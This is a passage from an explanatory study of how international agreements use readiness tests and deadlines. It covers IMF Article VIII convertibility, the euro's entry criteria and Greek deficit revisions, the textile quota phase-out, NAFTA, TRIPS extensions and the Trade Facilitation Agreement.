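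Britain had meanwhile tried a fixed date. To meet a condition of a large American loan, it made sterling convertible into dollars for current payments on 15 July 1947. Holders of sterling rushed to exchange it, and the government suspended convertibility on 20 August, less than six weeks later. The reversal probably made other European governments warier of promising a date.

In December 1958, 14 European countries made their currencies externally convertible, according to the IMF. Foreigners who earned francs or marks through trade could now exchange them freely, but a government could still restrict exchange by its own residents. The Bank of England records that the United Kingdom, France, West Germany, Italy, five other European countries and Peru accepted the full duty under Article VIII on 15 February 1961. Until then, only Canada, the United States and some Central American countries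 had done so. According to a United Nations meeting record, 21 IMF members were under Article VIII soon afterwards.

The economies that the negotiators mainly had in mind took about fourteen years instead of five, and poorer countries often took far longer. Simmons estimates that a new member had about a 25% chance of accepting Article VIII within five years, a 50% chance within 31 years and a 75% chance after 40 years. In her data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries were still in the transition in 56% of the yearly observations. It took until the 1990s for a clear majority of members to leave it.

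A government lost little by staying in the transition. Before 1977 it at least faced annual reviews by IMF staff, which countries under Article VIII could avoid. The Fund then extended its reviews to everyone, so countries in transition no longer faced extra scrutiny. The Fund itself sometimes preferred delay. Simmons found that countries borrowing from it were over 40% less likely to accept Article VIII at any given time, and its archives suggest that it advised countries short of foreign currency to wait. That advice was sensible, since a promise made in such conditions would not have been believable, but it removed another source of pressure.

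Neighbours had more influence. When the share of a region's countries under Article VIII rose by ten percentage points, the rate at which the others accepted it rose by about 31%. Simmons thinks governments were competing for trade and investment, and that a country looked risky if its rivals had all promised open payments and it had not. Competition led countries to accept Article VIII over about a generation, although it delayed the later Basel rules.

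### Did acceptance change behaviour?

Slow acceptance might be worthwhile if countries behaved differently after passing the test. Accepting Article VIII is permanent, but governments broke the promise often enough for researchers to study whether it changed their behavior. Simmons lists restrictions in Britain from 1967 to 1971 and in Italy from 1975 to 1982. The Dominican Republic was bound for all 31 years of her data and had restrictions in every one. Some of these restrictions may have been legal, because the Fund's board can approve temporary exceptions and Simmons did not check which ones it had approved.

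Her main analysis compares countries under the two articles, year by year, after adjusting for economic growth, foreign currency reserves, swings in trade prices and the time since each country last had restrictions. A country that had just lifted restrictions had an 87% chance of imposing them again if it was still in the transition, compared with 69% for an otherwise identical country under Article VIII. The gap was widest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country's last restriction, and had almost disappeared after six. Simmons concludes that the legal promise matters in the first years after restrictions end, when a government still has the officials to run currency controls and has to convince investors that it won't bring them back.

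Downs and colleagues' general objection to compliance figures applies strongly here. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) noted that IMF staff usually urged a country to remove its restrictions before accepting Article VIII, so the countries that accepted were the ones already behaving well. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before they signed. Countries behaved best in the year they signed and somewhat worse afterwards.

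To correct for this, von Stein used a statistical model with three linked parts, which covered which countries sign, whether signatories impose restrictions and whether other countries do. Linking the parts accounts for influences that can't be measured directly, such as how strongly a government believes in open markets. An influence like this could make a country both more likely to sign and less likely to impose restrictions, and the model keeps its effect from being attributed to the treaty. By this estimate, acceptance made a country 13 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions in its first year without them, and made almost no difference after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII worked mainly as a screen. Investors could learn which governments to trust from which ones signed, because the others were unwilling or unable to do what signing required.

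Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain countries. They also showed that much of the gap between the two estimates arose because von Stein adjusted differently for the passage of time, and that part of her model could not produce reliable estimates even with unlimited data. They then tried to match each of 66 countries that had signed with one that had not, but that had a similar economy and the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of them. A year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than their matches, with a margin of error from 4 to 43 points.

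Matching cannot rule out the hidden influences that worried von Stein, but it does deal with the most obvious problem, because the matched signatories had barely changed their behaviour before signing. All three estimates show some effect soon after a country lifts its restrictions or signs, so an early effect seems fairly secure, but estimates of how long it lasted vary with the method.

Von Stein also suggests that the Fund was probably better at keeping unready countries out than at bringing ready ones in, because it could withhold its encouragement but could not make any country sign. None of these studies can show how many countries would have coped with an earlier date, because none of the countries faced one.

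### A date for the euro

The Maastricht Treaty divided the move to a single European currency into three stages. The first had begun in July 1990 with the removal of most controls on capital. The second began in January 1994, when a forerunner of the European Central Bank started to prepare for the third. In that final stage, members would permanently fix their exchange rates and hand monetary policy to the new central bank. Each country had to pass five tests to enter the third stage.

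| Test | Limit | The eleven countries admitted in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget deficit | 3% of GDP, with some leeway just above it | all reported 3.0% or less for 1997 |
| Government debt | 60% of GDP, or falling towards it "at a satisfactory pace" | eight were above 60% |
| Inflation | 1.5 points above the three members with the most stable prices | all passed |
| Long-term interest rate | 2 points above the same three members | all passed |
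| Exchange rate | two years within the normal margins of the European exchange rate mechanism | Italy and Finland had been members for less than two years |

The treaty required governments to decide by the end of 1996 whether a majority of members passed the tests. If so, they could set a date for the third stage. If they had set no date by the end of 1997, the stage would begin on 1 January 1999 with whichever countries qualified, however few. There was no majority in 1996, so the automatic date applied. Eleven of the EU's fifteen members joined on that day. Britain and Denmark had negotiated the right to stay out, Sweden had avoided meeting the conditions, and Greece had failed the tests.

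Between the treaty's signing and the start date, a currency crisis forced Britain and Italy out of the exchange rate mechanism, and much of Europe went through a recession. The date held partly because keeping it required no further decision. Postponing it would have meant amending the treaty, which every member would have had to ratify, so it was far harder than delaying the EU's market-risk rules for banks.

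The approaching date also changed budgets. Italy's reported deficit fell from 6.7% of GDP in 1996 to 2.7% in 1997. Lower interest payments helped, because investors who expected Italy to join lent to it at lower rates. Investors' expectation that a country would pass therefore made it easier for that country to meet both the interest-rate test and the deficit test.

### Meeting the tests on time

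Governments would decide on entry in May 1998 using the figures for 1997, so finance ministers had more reason to raise revenue in that year than in any other. In 1997 the telephone company France Télécom paid the French government 37.5 billion francs, nearly 0.5% of GDP. In return, the government took over the pensions of the company's staff, which it would have to pay in later years. France reported a deficit of 3.0% of GDP and would have reported about 3.5% without the payment. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, accepted the arrangement under the accounting rules of the time. Under the current rules, such a payment would not reduce the deficit.

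Italy levied a one-year "tax for Europe" and later refunded part of it. Germany's finance minister, Theo Waigel, proposed to revalue the Bundesbank's gold and transfer some of the gain to the government. The Bundesbank objected publicly, and he dropped his plan to use the money for 1997. Germany had insisted on strict tests more than any other country, so its attempt is good evidence that the deadline put governments under pressure.

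These devices explain only a small part of the fall in deficits. Governments did not need them for the debt test, because its wording let governments decide who passed. Italy's debt had fallen from about 125% of GDP in 1994 to 122% in 1997. At that pace it would have taken more than half a century to reach 60%. The forerunner of the European Central Bank expressed concern about Italy and Belgium, whose debt was just as high, but it could only advise. The Commission recommended admitting both countries, and the governments did.

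A strict reading of the debt test would have excluded Germany, whose debt was 61.3% of GDP and rising, and a European currency without Germany made no sense. The governments were also judging one another, so a minister who rejected a neighbour's figures could expect close attention to his own. The exchange-rate test had also become easier to pass. After the currency crisis, ministers had widened the mechanism's margins from 2.25% to 15% on either side of the central rate, and they then accepted the wider band as sufficient.

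The EU applied its entry test for the euro more strictly when less depended on the result. Lithuania applied to join in 2006 with average inflation of 2.7%, against a limit of 2.6%. The EU rejected it, and it did not join until 2015. Lithuania was small and had little influence, which may explain part of the difference, but rejecting it also did not threaten a start date shared with other countries.

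### The Greek figures

Greece joined the euro on 1 January 2001, two years after the first members. When governments approved its entry in June 2000, its reported deficit for 1999 was 1.6% of GDP, below the 3% limit. In 2004 a newly elected Greek government reopened the accounts, and Eurostat published revised figures that November. The revisions raised the deficit for 1999 to 3.4% and the deficit for 1998 from 2.5% to 4.3%, which put Greece over the limit in both years.

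The revision mainly added military equipment that the old figures had left out and corrected overstated surpluses in the social security funds. The politicians who had taken Greece into the euro replied that their successors had counted weapons when the government paid for them instead of when it received them. Their argument has some merit, since Eurostat made delivery the general rule in 2006, but it does not explain the social security figures. The currency swap that Goldman Sachs arranged to make Greece's debt look smaller dates from 2001, after entry, although it often appears in accounts of how the country got in.

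Nobody outside Greece had audited the original numbers. Each country's statistical office compiled the figures, with help from the finance ministry and the central bank, and sent them to Brussels twice a year. In Greece the statistical office was part of the ministry of economy and finance, which was also responsible for passing the test. Eurostat could ask questions and rule on accounting methods, as it had with France Télécom, but it had no right to inspect a government's accounts.

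After the 2004 scandal, the Commission asked for powers like an auditor's, but member governments refused. From the end of 2005 Eurostat could make special visits to a country when it saw a serious risk of error, but only to examine methods. Then in October 2009 Greece announced that its deficit for that year would be 12.5% of GDP instead of the 3.7% it had forecast in the spring. The announcement set off the euro area's debt crisis, and the final figure was over 15%. In 2010 governments gave Eurostat access to the underlying accounts of central and local government and of social security funds. A 2011 law added fines of up to 0.2% of GDP for misreporting. Spain paid the first fine, nearly €19 million, in 2015 over hidden health spending in the region of Valencia.

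Eurostat's powers do not fully protect the people who supply the numbers. Andreas Georgiou ran the new, independent Greek statistical office that produced the final figure for 2009. Eurostat accepted the figure, but in 2017 a Greek court convicted him of breach of duty for sending it without his board's approval.

### What a deadline adds to a test

Article XIV and the Maastricht Treaty both tied the next stage to a country's readiness, and the main difference was what would happen if nobody made a decision. An IMF member that did nothing stayed in the transition, whereas the euro would begin even if EU governments did nothing. IMF members therefore had little reason to falsify their readiness, since they could wait, while a government that failed the euro's test would be left out as its neighbours went ahead. The fear of being left out led governments to make real budget cuts, but it also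 made accounting tricks attractive.

Besides having a date, the euro offered a large and visible reward in membership, whereas the IMF gave no direct reward for accepting Article VIII. Countries with little to gain from accepting it might well have ignored a deadline. Once a country had joined the euro, the prospect of membership could no longer motivate it to keep meeting the conditions. France and Germany both exceeded the 3% deficit limit in the early 2000s, and in November 2003 the other finance ministers declined to take the next step towards penalties against them.

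In the invented paint agreement, the largest cut never happens if the expert panel never reports, so manufacturers who want to keep the additive have a reason to want more research. Negotiators could instead make the cut automatic unless the panel finds, by a fixed date, that no substitute is safe. Manufacturers would then try to influence that finding, so negotiators would need to choose a panel with no stake in the answer and give it access to the test data from the start. Eurostat did not get similar access to government accounts until nine years after Greece had joined the euro.

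## Did trade agreements open markets on schedule?

The 1994 Agreement on Textiles and Clothing set a date for four decades of quotas on clothing imports to end automatically, much as the euro had an automatic start date. The importing countries met that date, but they put off almost all of the real opening until then, and within a year the largest of them had placed new limits on imports from China. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), between the United States, Canada and Mexico, cut tariffs on schedule from 1994 to 2008. But the United States kept long-haul Mexican trucks out for more than a decade after the date it had promised to admit them.

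### Freeing what was already free

Rich countries began to limit cotton imports from poorer ones in the early 1960s, supposedly for a short time, and in 1974 they extended the limits to wool and synthetic fibres. Each quota capped imports of one type of product from one country, such as cotton trousers from China. By 1994 the United States, the European Union, Canada and Norway had about 1,300 of these quotas between them (Malaga and Mohanty, *The Agreement on Textiles and Clothing*, 2003).

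The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995 with a plan to end these quotas. Its *Agreement on Textiles and Clothing (ATC)* (1994) required each importing country to bring its textile trade, in four steps, under the normal trade rules, which forbid such quotas. Each step had to cover a set share of the country's 1990 import volume. The table compares these shares with the number of quotas removed at each step, as counted in Mayer's *Not Totally Naked* (2004).

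| 1 January | Share of 1990 imports to bring under normal rules | US quotas removed (of 758) | EU quotas removed (of 218) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| 1998 | 17% | 14 | 14 |
| 2002 | 18% | 43 | 37 |
| 2005 | 49% | 701 | 167 |

(Mayer prints 27 for the EU in 2002, but his totals imply 37.)

Importers met every percentage in the second column, but they could do so without removing many quotas. The percentages applied to a list that included every product restricted by at least one importer, so each importer's list contained goods it had never restricted itself. *China's Experience under the Multi-Fiber Arrangement (MFA) and the Agreement on Textiles* (Brambilla, Khandelwal and Schott, 2010) reports that the United States imported 17.1 billion square metres of listed products in 1990, of which only 12.2 billion were under quota. The other 4.9 billion made up 29% of the total,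 and the first two steps together required 33%. The United States could therefore meet nearly all of its obligations for seven years with products that were not under quota, and its first step included tents and life jackets.

Each step had to include something from each of four groups (yarns, fabrics, made-up articles such as curtains, and clothing), but the agreement set no minimum for any group. Measuring by volume also helped importing countries put off freeing clothing, because a square metre of cheap fabric counted as much as a square metre of expensive clothing. In its first two steps the United States freed 33.2% of its 1990 imports by volume, but clothing accounted for only 3.9 percentage points of that. All the goods freed in those steps were about 17% of imports by value.

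The agreement also made the remaining quotas grow faster. Importers had to raise each quota's yearly growth rate by 16% in the first stage, by a further 25% in the second and by 27% in the third. A quota growing by 6% a year would then grow by 6.96%, then 8.7%, then about 11%. Malaga and Mohanty calculate that such a quota would rise from 100 units in 1994 to about 225 by the end, compared with 179 under the old rate. But a quota that started at 1% growth would reach only 116, compared with 110.5. Exporters complained that the most important products had started with low growth rates, so the acceleration added little.

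The agreement let countries delay, but it did not require them to. Norway had abolished all 54 of its quotas by the start of 2001, four years early.

### Why exporters had no case

A Textiles Monitoring Body supervised the agreement, relying mainly on what governments reported to it. It could only make recommendations, which governments promised to "endeavour to accept in full". An exporting country that was still dissatisfied could take its complaint to the WTO's ordinary dispute procedure, which can authorise trade sanctions.

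That route was of little use against back-loading, because the importers had not broken any rule. The text did not require them to free a certain share of the products they actually restricted, and it let them choose which products to free. Exporters argued that Article 1.5 called for gradual removal of restrictions throughout the ten years, because it said members "should allow for continuous autonomous industrial adjustment and increased competition in their markets". The importers replied that they had met every required percentage and would finish on the last day. Malaga and Mohanty agree with the importers on the law, and add that exporters should have expected this conduct when they signed.

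This was gaming, as the first section uses the term. The defect was in the unit of measurement. If the percentages had applied to the 12.2 billion square metres under quota, the United States would have had to free about 2 billion of them in 1995. Better verification would not have prevented the gaming, since everyone could see which products each country had chosen.

### The last day

As 2005 approached, the industries that had used the schedule to postpone competition asked for more time. In March 2004 textile associations from the United States, Turkey and Mexico met in Istanbul and called for the quotas to continue until the end of 2007. By June about 40 associations from some 20 countries had joined them, according to *Assuring Development Gains from the International Trading System and Trade Negotiations* (2004), a note by the UN trade and development body, UNCTAD. Some exporting countries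 were also worried, because quotas guaranteed small suppliers part of a market that China might otherwise take. Mauritius, supported by Bangladesh and Nepal, asked for an emergency WTO meeting, but the members did not agree to hold one.

The quotas ended on 1 January 2005. The agreement's final article reads "There shall be no extension of this Agreement", and the WTO describes it as the organisation's only agreement with "self-destruction built in". Governments could still have negotiated a new agreement, but developing countries had accepted other parts of the 1994 trade package partly in exchange for the end of quotas. Both UNCTAD and Mayer warned that reopening the textile agreement could unravel the whole bargain. Exporters had no later step to withhold, as parties do in Lockwood and Thomas's model, but they could use the rest of the package as leverage. Western retailers and importers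 also lobbied to keep the date because they wanted cheaper clothes.

Chinese textile and clothing exports to the United States rose by 39% in quantity in 2005, and by about 270% in the goods whose quotas ended that January. China had joined the WTO only in December 2001, so its quotas from the first three steps all ended in January 2002, and its exports of the third-step goods then roughly quadrupled. Brambilla and colleagues conclude that the response to the final step in 2005 was predictable from the responses to the earlier ones.

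Importing governments could respond because China's terms of entry let other members cap its textile exports until the end of 2008. In June 2005 the EU and China agreed to limit ten of the 35 categories that had just been freed, according to Leatherbiz's *EU, China agree textile deal*. The deal capped growth in those categories at 8 to 12.5% a year until the end of 2007. The European Commission said this would give EU producers "a period of adjustment", which the previous ten years had also been meant to provide. In November the United States and China agreed to limits on 34 products for 2006 to 2008, compared with 19 under the emergency limits already in force, according to *Benefits from Establishing Quotas on Certain Chinese Apparel Exports* (2005), a fact sheet from the Office of the US Trade Representative.

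The new limits were higher than the old ones. The last of the old quotas let China sell the United States 2.4 million dozen pairs of cotton trousers in 2004. China sold 18.4 million dozen in 2005, and the new limit for 2006 was 19.7 million dozen, about eight times the old quota. The final step therefore opened the market a great deal, even for the products that governments tried hardest to protect.

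### Did ten years help anyone adjust?

UNCTAD concluded that the importing countries had missed the chance of "a soft landing". Buelens (2005), in *Trade Adjustments following the Removal of Textile and Clothing Quotas*, likewise argued that producers and governments should have used the ten years better. A back-loaded schedule doesn't have to prevent adjustment, though. A manufacturer that believes the final date can retrain staff, move into specialised fabrics or close old plants at its own pace, and longer protection gives it more income to pay for this. But it may instead wait and then lobby for an extension, as many did.

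The industry did shrink while the quotas were still in place. According to Buelens, employment in textiles and clothing fell from about 1.5 million in 1995 to about 850,000 in 2002 in the United States, and by about a fifth in the EU. The United States had removed only 14 of its 758 quotas before 2002, so the schedule's early steps can't have caused much of the American decline. New machinery accounted for part of it, as did imports from countries with preferential access, such as Mexico. Latin America's share of American clothing imports rose from 22% in 1995 to 30% in 2000. As in Staiger's model, the final step may have been easier to keep because workers had already left, but here it was other trade agreements that led them to leave.

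Perhaps for this reason, the final step did less visible damage to American workers than forecasters had feared. *U.S. Clothing and Textile Trade with China and the World*, a 2007 Congressional Research Service study, found no clear evidence that the end of the quotas was a major cause of recent job losses in the industry. The effect is hard to judge because the new limits on China softened the shock before anyone could measure it in full.

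Much of the shock fell on exporters other than China. Shipments to the United States from almost every other country fell in 2005, and sub-Saharan Africa's clothing exports dropped abruptly after several years of strong growth. These countries had built factories partly because quotas held back China, and the schedule gave them little practice in competing without that help before the quotas ended. It is clearer that back-loading kept markets from opening gradually than that it denied importers' industries time to adjust. The importing governments delayed their most demanding step as long as the agreement allowed, as Downs and colleagues would expect, but they took it when it was due.

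### Tariffs and trucks under NAFTA

Under NAFTA, importing governments had no such choice. The American tariff schedule listed 8,843 products and put nearly all of them in categories that fixed the date of each cut. Some tariffs fell to zero on 1 January 1994. Most of the others fell in equal yearly steps over five, ten or fifteen years, so a 10% tariff in the ten-year category fell by one percentage point every January. The last cuts between the United States and Mexico came on 1 January 2008. At least in the early years, the duties importers paid on goods whose tariffs were being phased out closely followed the schedule.

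The agreement also set a timetable for opening US roads to Mexican trucks. At the time, a Mexican truck carrying goods to Chicago generally had to transfer them to an American truck near the border. The United States was to open its border states to Mexican trucking companies in 1995 and the whole country in 2000, according to Frittelli's *North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) Implementation* (2010). In 1995 the US government declined to go ahead, saying Mexican trucks were not safe enough.

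Mexico began a formal complaint in 1998, and a panel of arbitrators gave its final report on 6 February 2001, according to Arnett (2003). The panel held that the United States had broken the agreement by refusing to consider any Mexican carrier's application, and that weaknesses in Mexico's truck regulation did not excuse a blanket refusal. But it accepted that safety mattered and said the United States could set different requirements for Mexican carriers than for American and Canadian ones.

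The ruling gave Mexico the right to retaliate, but two Mexican presidents held off, hoping for a settlement, according to AS/COA's *Mexico and U.S. Remove Roadblocks for NAFTA Trucking Provisions*. The Bush administration began a trial programme in September 2007, and Congress cut off its funding in March 2009. Mexico then put tariffs on American goods worth $2.4 billion a year in exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Mexico Economic Relations* (2012). The goods included apples, pork and personal care products, which gave American farmers and manufacturers outside the trucking industry a reason to want the dispute settled.

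The two governments signed a settlement on 6 July 2011. Mexico immediately halved its tariffs of 5 to 25% and promised to remove the rest within months (Claims Journal, 2011). Mexican trucks would have to meet American safety standards and carry electronic monitors that recorded drivers' hours. The first long-haul truck under the new pilot programme crossed the border in October 2011, nearly twelve years after the United States was due to open all its roads.

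Retaliation seems to have helped, since in the eight years after the favourable ruling Mexico had gained only a trial programme that Congress could cancel. It was probably not the only cause, because the 2007 trial began without any tariffs and the monitoring rules let American officials answer the safety objection. The United States had openly refused to comply, so nobody needed to detect the breach, but it faced almost no penalty until 2009.

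A scheduled change is also less secure when officials must still approve each case after the date has passed. Customs officers applied a lower tariff each January because the rate was already in the law, and stopping the cut would have required a new decision. Mexican trucking firms needed permits, so an American agency could block the opening by not processing their applications.

### How trade moves around a dated cut

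NAFTA's text sets out each tariff cut years in advance, so economists have used it to study whether a gradual schedule produces gradual change. In *Phase out tariffs, phase in trade*, Besedes, Kohl and Lake (2019) matched the US schedule to import records for 1989 to 2016 to explain why imports from Mexico kept growing unusually fast for about ten years after 1994. The obvious explanation was that tariffs had also fallen over about ten years.

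To isolate the effect of the tariff cuts, the study compares two groups of goods. After NAFTA, average US imports of goods whose tariffs fell grew about 80% more from Mexico than from countries without a US trade agreement. Imports of goods that had been duty-free all along also grew about 39% more from Mexico, so other effects of NAFTA or changes in the Mexican economy must have raised imports too. Dividing 1.80 by 1.39 leaves an effect of about 30% for the tariff cuts. With fuller controls, the estimate rises to about 45%.

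Import growth did not closely follow the timing of the tariff cuts. Imports of goods whose tariffs went to zero at once in 1994 kept growing until about 2000, when they were about two and a half times what the comparison implied. Imports of goods with five-year schedules levelled off only about two years later, after a larger rise that matched their larger tariff cuts. Imports of goods with schedules of ten years or more showed no clear steady climb and ended up only about 50 to 80% higher, although their average tariff cut was about the same as for goods whose tariffs were removed at once.

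Most of the growth came from products Mexico had not previously sold to the United States and from goods that gradually reached more parts of the country. Mexican firms needed years to find distributors and customers, whether the tariff ended at once or in stages. Negotiators probably gave the longest schedules to the goods whose American producers were most worried, so the weak growth in that group may be due more to the goods themselves than to the pace of the cuts. Besedes and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the categories largely followed those in an earlier American agreement with Canada. Their results suggest that an immediate tariff cut need not cause a sudden surge in imports, at least where sellers still have to build a market. Chinese clothing makers in 2005, by contrast, already had buyers and factories, and only quotas limited their sales.

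Over a few weeks, however, the date of a cut matters a lot. If a tariff falls by one percentage point in January, a company saves $10,000 by delaying $1 million of imports from December, provided it has enough stock to keep selling. In *How Does Trade Respond to Anticipated Tariff Changes*, Khan and Khederlarian (2018) looked for such delays in monthly American imports from Mexico between 1990 and 1999. They compared these imports with those from countries that had no such agreement, and used European imports to control for changes in each exporter's sales worldwide.

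For each percentage point of the coming tariff cut, imports were 6% lower in November and December relative to the middle of the year, and 12% higher in the first months after the cut relative to the months just before it. The swings were larger for goods that store well, and there was no significant effect for goods outside the gradual schedules. Use of the goods changed much less than shipments did, because shops were selling from stock. Yearly figures therefore exaggerate how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. Allowing for stocks reduces Khan and Khederlarian's one-year estimate of the percentage rise in purchases for a 1% fall in relative price from 4.2 to 2.5.

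Buyers instead stock up early when they expect a barrier to rise. Before China joined the WTO, the US government decided every year whether to renew its low tariffs on Chinese goods. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2019) found that imports rose ahead of each decision and fell after renewal. A schedule that phases out a product, as in the invented paint agreement, would give manufacturers the same reason to stock up before each lower ceiling took effect. An inspector who counted only the next year's purchases would then record a cut in use that had not yet happened, so the agreement would need to count warehouse stocks too.

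## What happened when countries were given extra time or chose their own dates?

The textile quotas ended on the promised day partly because the agreement allowed no extension. Other WTO agreements are more flexible. The poorest members originally had until 2006 to meet the WTO's standard for protecting patents and copyright, and now have until 2034. Developing countries chose their own dates for simplifying customs procedures and have met most of them, at least formally. China joined the WTO in 2001 on a strict timetable and cut its tariffs on time. But no foreign card network processed domestic payments there until 2020, more than thirteen years after the date by which the United States says China had promised to open that market.

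### A deadline that keeps moving

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, took effect in January 1995. It requires members to protect patents, copyright and trademarks to a common minimum standard, including twenty-year patents on new medicines. Rich countries had one year to comply and developing countries had five. The least developed countries, a United Nations category for the poorest and most vulnerable economies, had eleven. In the meantime they had to follow only a few basic provisions, mainly against discrimination by nationality.

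| Decided in | General deadline | Deadline for medicines |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 (original text) | January 2006 | January 2006 |
| 2002 | – | January 2016 |
| 2005 | July 2013 | – |
| 2013 | July 2021 | – |
| 2015 | – | January 2033 |
| 2021 | July 2034 | – |

After a 2001 declaration on public health, members set a separate date for medicines so that access to cheap copies of patented drugs would not depend on the wider negotiation. The general exemption also covers medicines, and now lasts eighteen months longer than the exemption specifically for them.

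The TRIPS Council, in which every WTO member has a seat, decides on extensions by consensus, so a single objection could block one. But under the agreement the Council "shall" extend the period when a least developed country makes a properly reasoned request, so members argue about the length and the terms. They approved the 2013 extension unanimously, but only after negotiating its terms, according to Managing IP's *Poorest countries granted TRIPs extension*. In 2005 richer members obtained a promise that the poorest would not weaken their existing laws during the extension. Since 2013 the poorest have only expressed their "determination" to preserve the progress they have made.

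Before the 2021 decision, the least developed countries asked to keep the exemption until twelve years after they left that UN category. Each country got thirteen years, or until it left the category if that came first. The South Centre (2021), a policy institute run by developing countries, regretted that the decision fell short of the request. Khin Myo Myo Aye points out in *Effects of the TRIPS transition period extension on Myanmar* that members agreed only two days before the old deadline.

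Apart from the wording, other members have little to gain from refusing. These are small markets for patented goods, and a refusal would immediately put more than thirty governments in breach without helping any of them set up an office that could examine patents. A wealthy government that then brought a case against one of them would look like a bully and recover little for its companies.

There is also a good case that renewal is the right outcome. A patent system needs trained examiners, judges and customs officers, and a poor country that pays for them mostly protects inventions made elsewhere. Switzerland and Italy did not grant patents on medicines themselves until the late 1970s, when both already had large drug industries. With no WTO duty to grant patents on medicines, Bangladesh has built an industry that makes nearly all the medicines sold there. EIFL, which works with libraries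 in developing countries, welcomed the 2021 extension because it lets governments write generous copyright exceptions for education and research.

But the extensions have not been tied to any programme for removing the need for them. TRIPS requires rich countries to encourage their companies to transfer technology to the poorest countries, which have long complained that little has come of it. As with the inequality in the first section, a later date helps only if something changes before it arrives. The WTO's 2021 decision, *Extension of the Transition Period Under Article 66.1*, expressly preserves the right to ask for more time after 2034, so governments have little reason to prepare for that year.

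The trigger based on leaving the UN category is probably more important than the one based on a fixed date. It links the obligation to a country's development, which was the reason for the delay. But a country then loses the exemption at the same time as other trade privileges reserved for the poorest countries, which is why these countries wanted the extra twelve years.

### India's deadline

India faced a firmer deadline. Its 1970 patent law protected the process for making a medicine but not the medicine itself, so Indian companies could legally copy a foreign drug if they found another way to make it. TRIPS gave developing countries with such laws until 1 January 2005 to introduce full patents, and did not provide for an extension. The Indian government issued a temporary decree in the last week of December 2004, and parliament passed the permanent law in March 2005.

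India had missed an earlier step. From 1995 it was supposed to accept patent applications for medicines and keep them in a "mailbox" until 2005, but parliament did not pass the necessary law. The United States won a WTO case against India over this in 1997, and India changed its law in 1999. The Indian government therefore knew by 2005 that missing the final step would probably bring another case. Thousands of applications were also waiting in the mailbox by then.

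India also limited the cost. Under the new law, a new form of a known drug can be patented only if it works better than the old one. In 2013 India's Supreme Court relied on that rule to deny the Swiss company Novartis a patent on its cancer drug Glivec. Drug companies objected strongly, but no government has challenged the rule at the WTO. TRIPS leaves members some freedom to decide what counts as an invention.

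India met its deadline, but it had a working patent office, experienced trade lawyers and some companies that wanted patents, so its example does not show that Malawi or Nepal could have done the same. It does suggest that countries are more likely to meet a deadline when the agreement offers no extension and another member is willing to sue. For the poorest countries, WTO members kept the ambitious TRIPS standard and postponed the deadline. A simpler standard with a permanent exemption for medicines might have been easier for these countries to introduce on time, but patent holders would have lost the prospect of full protection later.

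### Choosing a date

The Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since February 2017, deals with delays and paperwork at borders. Its 36 measures range from publishing customs fees to setting up a "single window", one place where a trader can submit every document that the border agencies need. Rich members had to apply all of them at once. Each developing member sorts the measures into three categories for itself:

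- Category A measures apply immediately, or after one year in a least developed country.
- Category B measures apply from a later date that the country chooses.
- Category C measures also apply from a later date, but the country needs outside help to carry them out.

Under Article 17 of the agreement, a country that expects to miss one of its dates can use an early-warning procedure. Suppose a developing country's single window is due on 31 December. By early September, 120 days ahead, it must tell the WTO's trade facilitation committee why it will be late and propose a new date. It then gets up to 18 extra months without needing anyone's approval. A least developed country has to give only 90 days' notice and can take up to three extra years. A longer or second extension requires the committee's consent, and the committee must give the request "sympathetic consideration".

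Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, for example, asked for another year to start measuring how long customs takes to release goods. It expected its single window to begin operating in 2026 and supply the data. The committee agreed to move the date to 31 December 2026.

By June 2026, 52 members had made 386 such requests, according to the WTO's *Update on ratifications and notifications* (2026). Of these, 174 were repeat requests. Members most often sought more time for the single window, followed by cooperation between border agencies. Both require several ministries to share information and agree on who is in charge, which takes longer than publishing a list of fees.

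The committee has been stricter about the deadline for requesting extra time than about the deadline for implementing a measure. Of the 364 requests before the June meeting, 94 arrived late, and the committee had approved only 28 of those. A government can postpone a measure quite easily if it plans ahead, but it may be in breach if it loses track of its dates. The WTO now emails reminders to officials who subscribe.

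The WTO does not publish the share of chosen dates that have moved, but it is probably below a fifth. At most about 320 postponement requests can have succeeded. If each had concerned a different one of the 1,144 Category C measures, countries would have postponed 28% of those measures. Some requests were repeats and others concerned Category B, so the share of all chosen dates that have moved is lower. The share will rise because many dates have yet to arrive. At the end of 2025, members had 318 measures due in the following two years, according to the WTO's *Trade Facilitation Agreement Definitive Implementation Dates* (2025).

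That list also suggests that some governments chose their dates without much planning. Comoros had eighteen measures due on 31 December 2026, including the single window, and Gabon had fifteen due exactly a year later. A small customs service is unlikely to finish that many reforms on the same day.

### How much have they carried out?

WTO members finished their second review of the Trade Facilitation Agreement on 4 December 2026. The WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026) puts the overall implementation rate at 89.6%, up from 71.6% five years earlier. For least developed countries, the rate rose from 34.2% to 72.3%. The WTO's breakdown of the total implies a rate of about 90% for the other developing members. Rich members count as 100% because they had no transition period.

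The WTO calculates these commitment rates from governments' own reports. A measure can therefore count as implemented because its date has arrived, even if traders at the border have noticed no difference. UNCTAD's *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026) compared the official record with detailed assessments in 26 developing countries. It found a different level of implementation for 89% of commitments, and in 77% of cases countries had done less than they had reported.

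UNCTAD advises these governments and supplies the tool it used for the comparison, so the 26 may not be typical. Its assessments may also rate a nearly finished measure as only partly implemented, while the official record has no category for partial implementation. Even so, the gap is so large that 72.3% looks more like an upper limit for the poorest members than a measurement. These members risk little by overstating their progress, because other members cannot bring a dispute over a least developed country's Category B or C measure until eight years after that country implements it.

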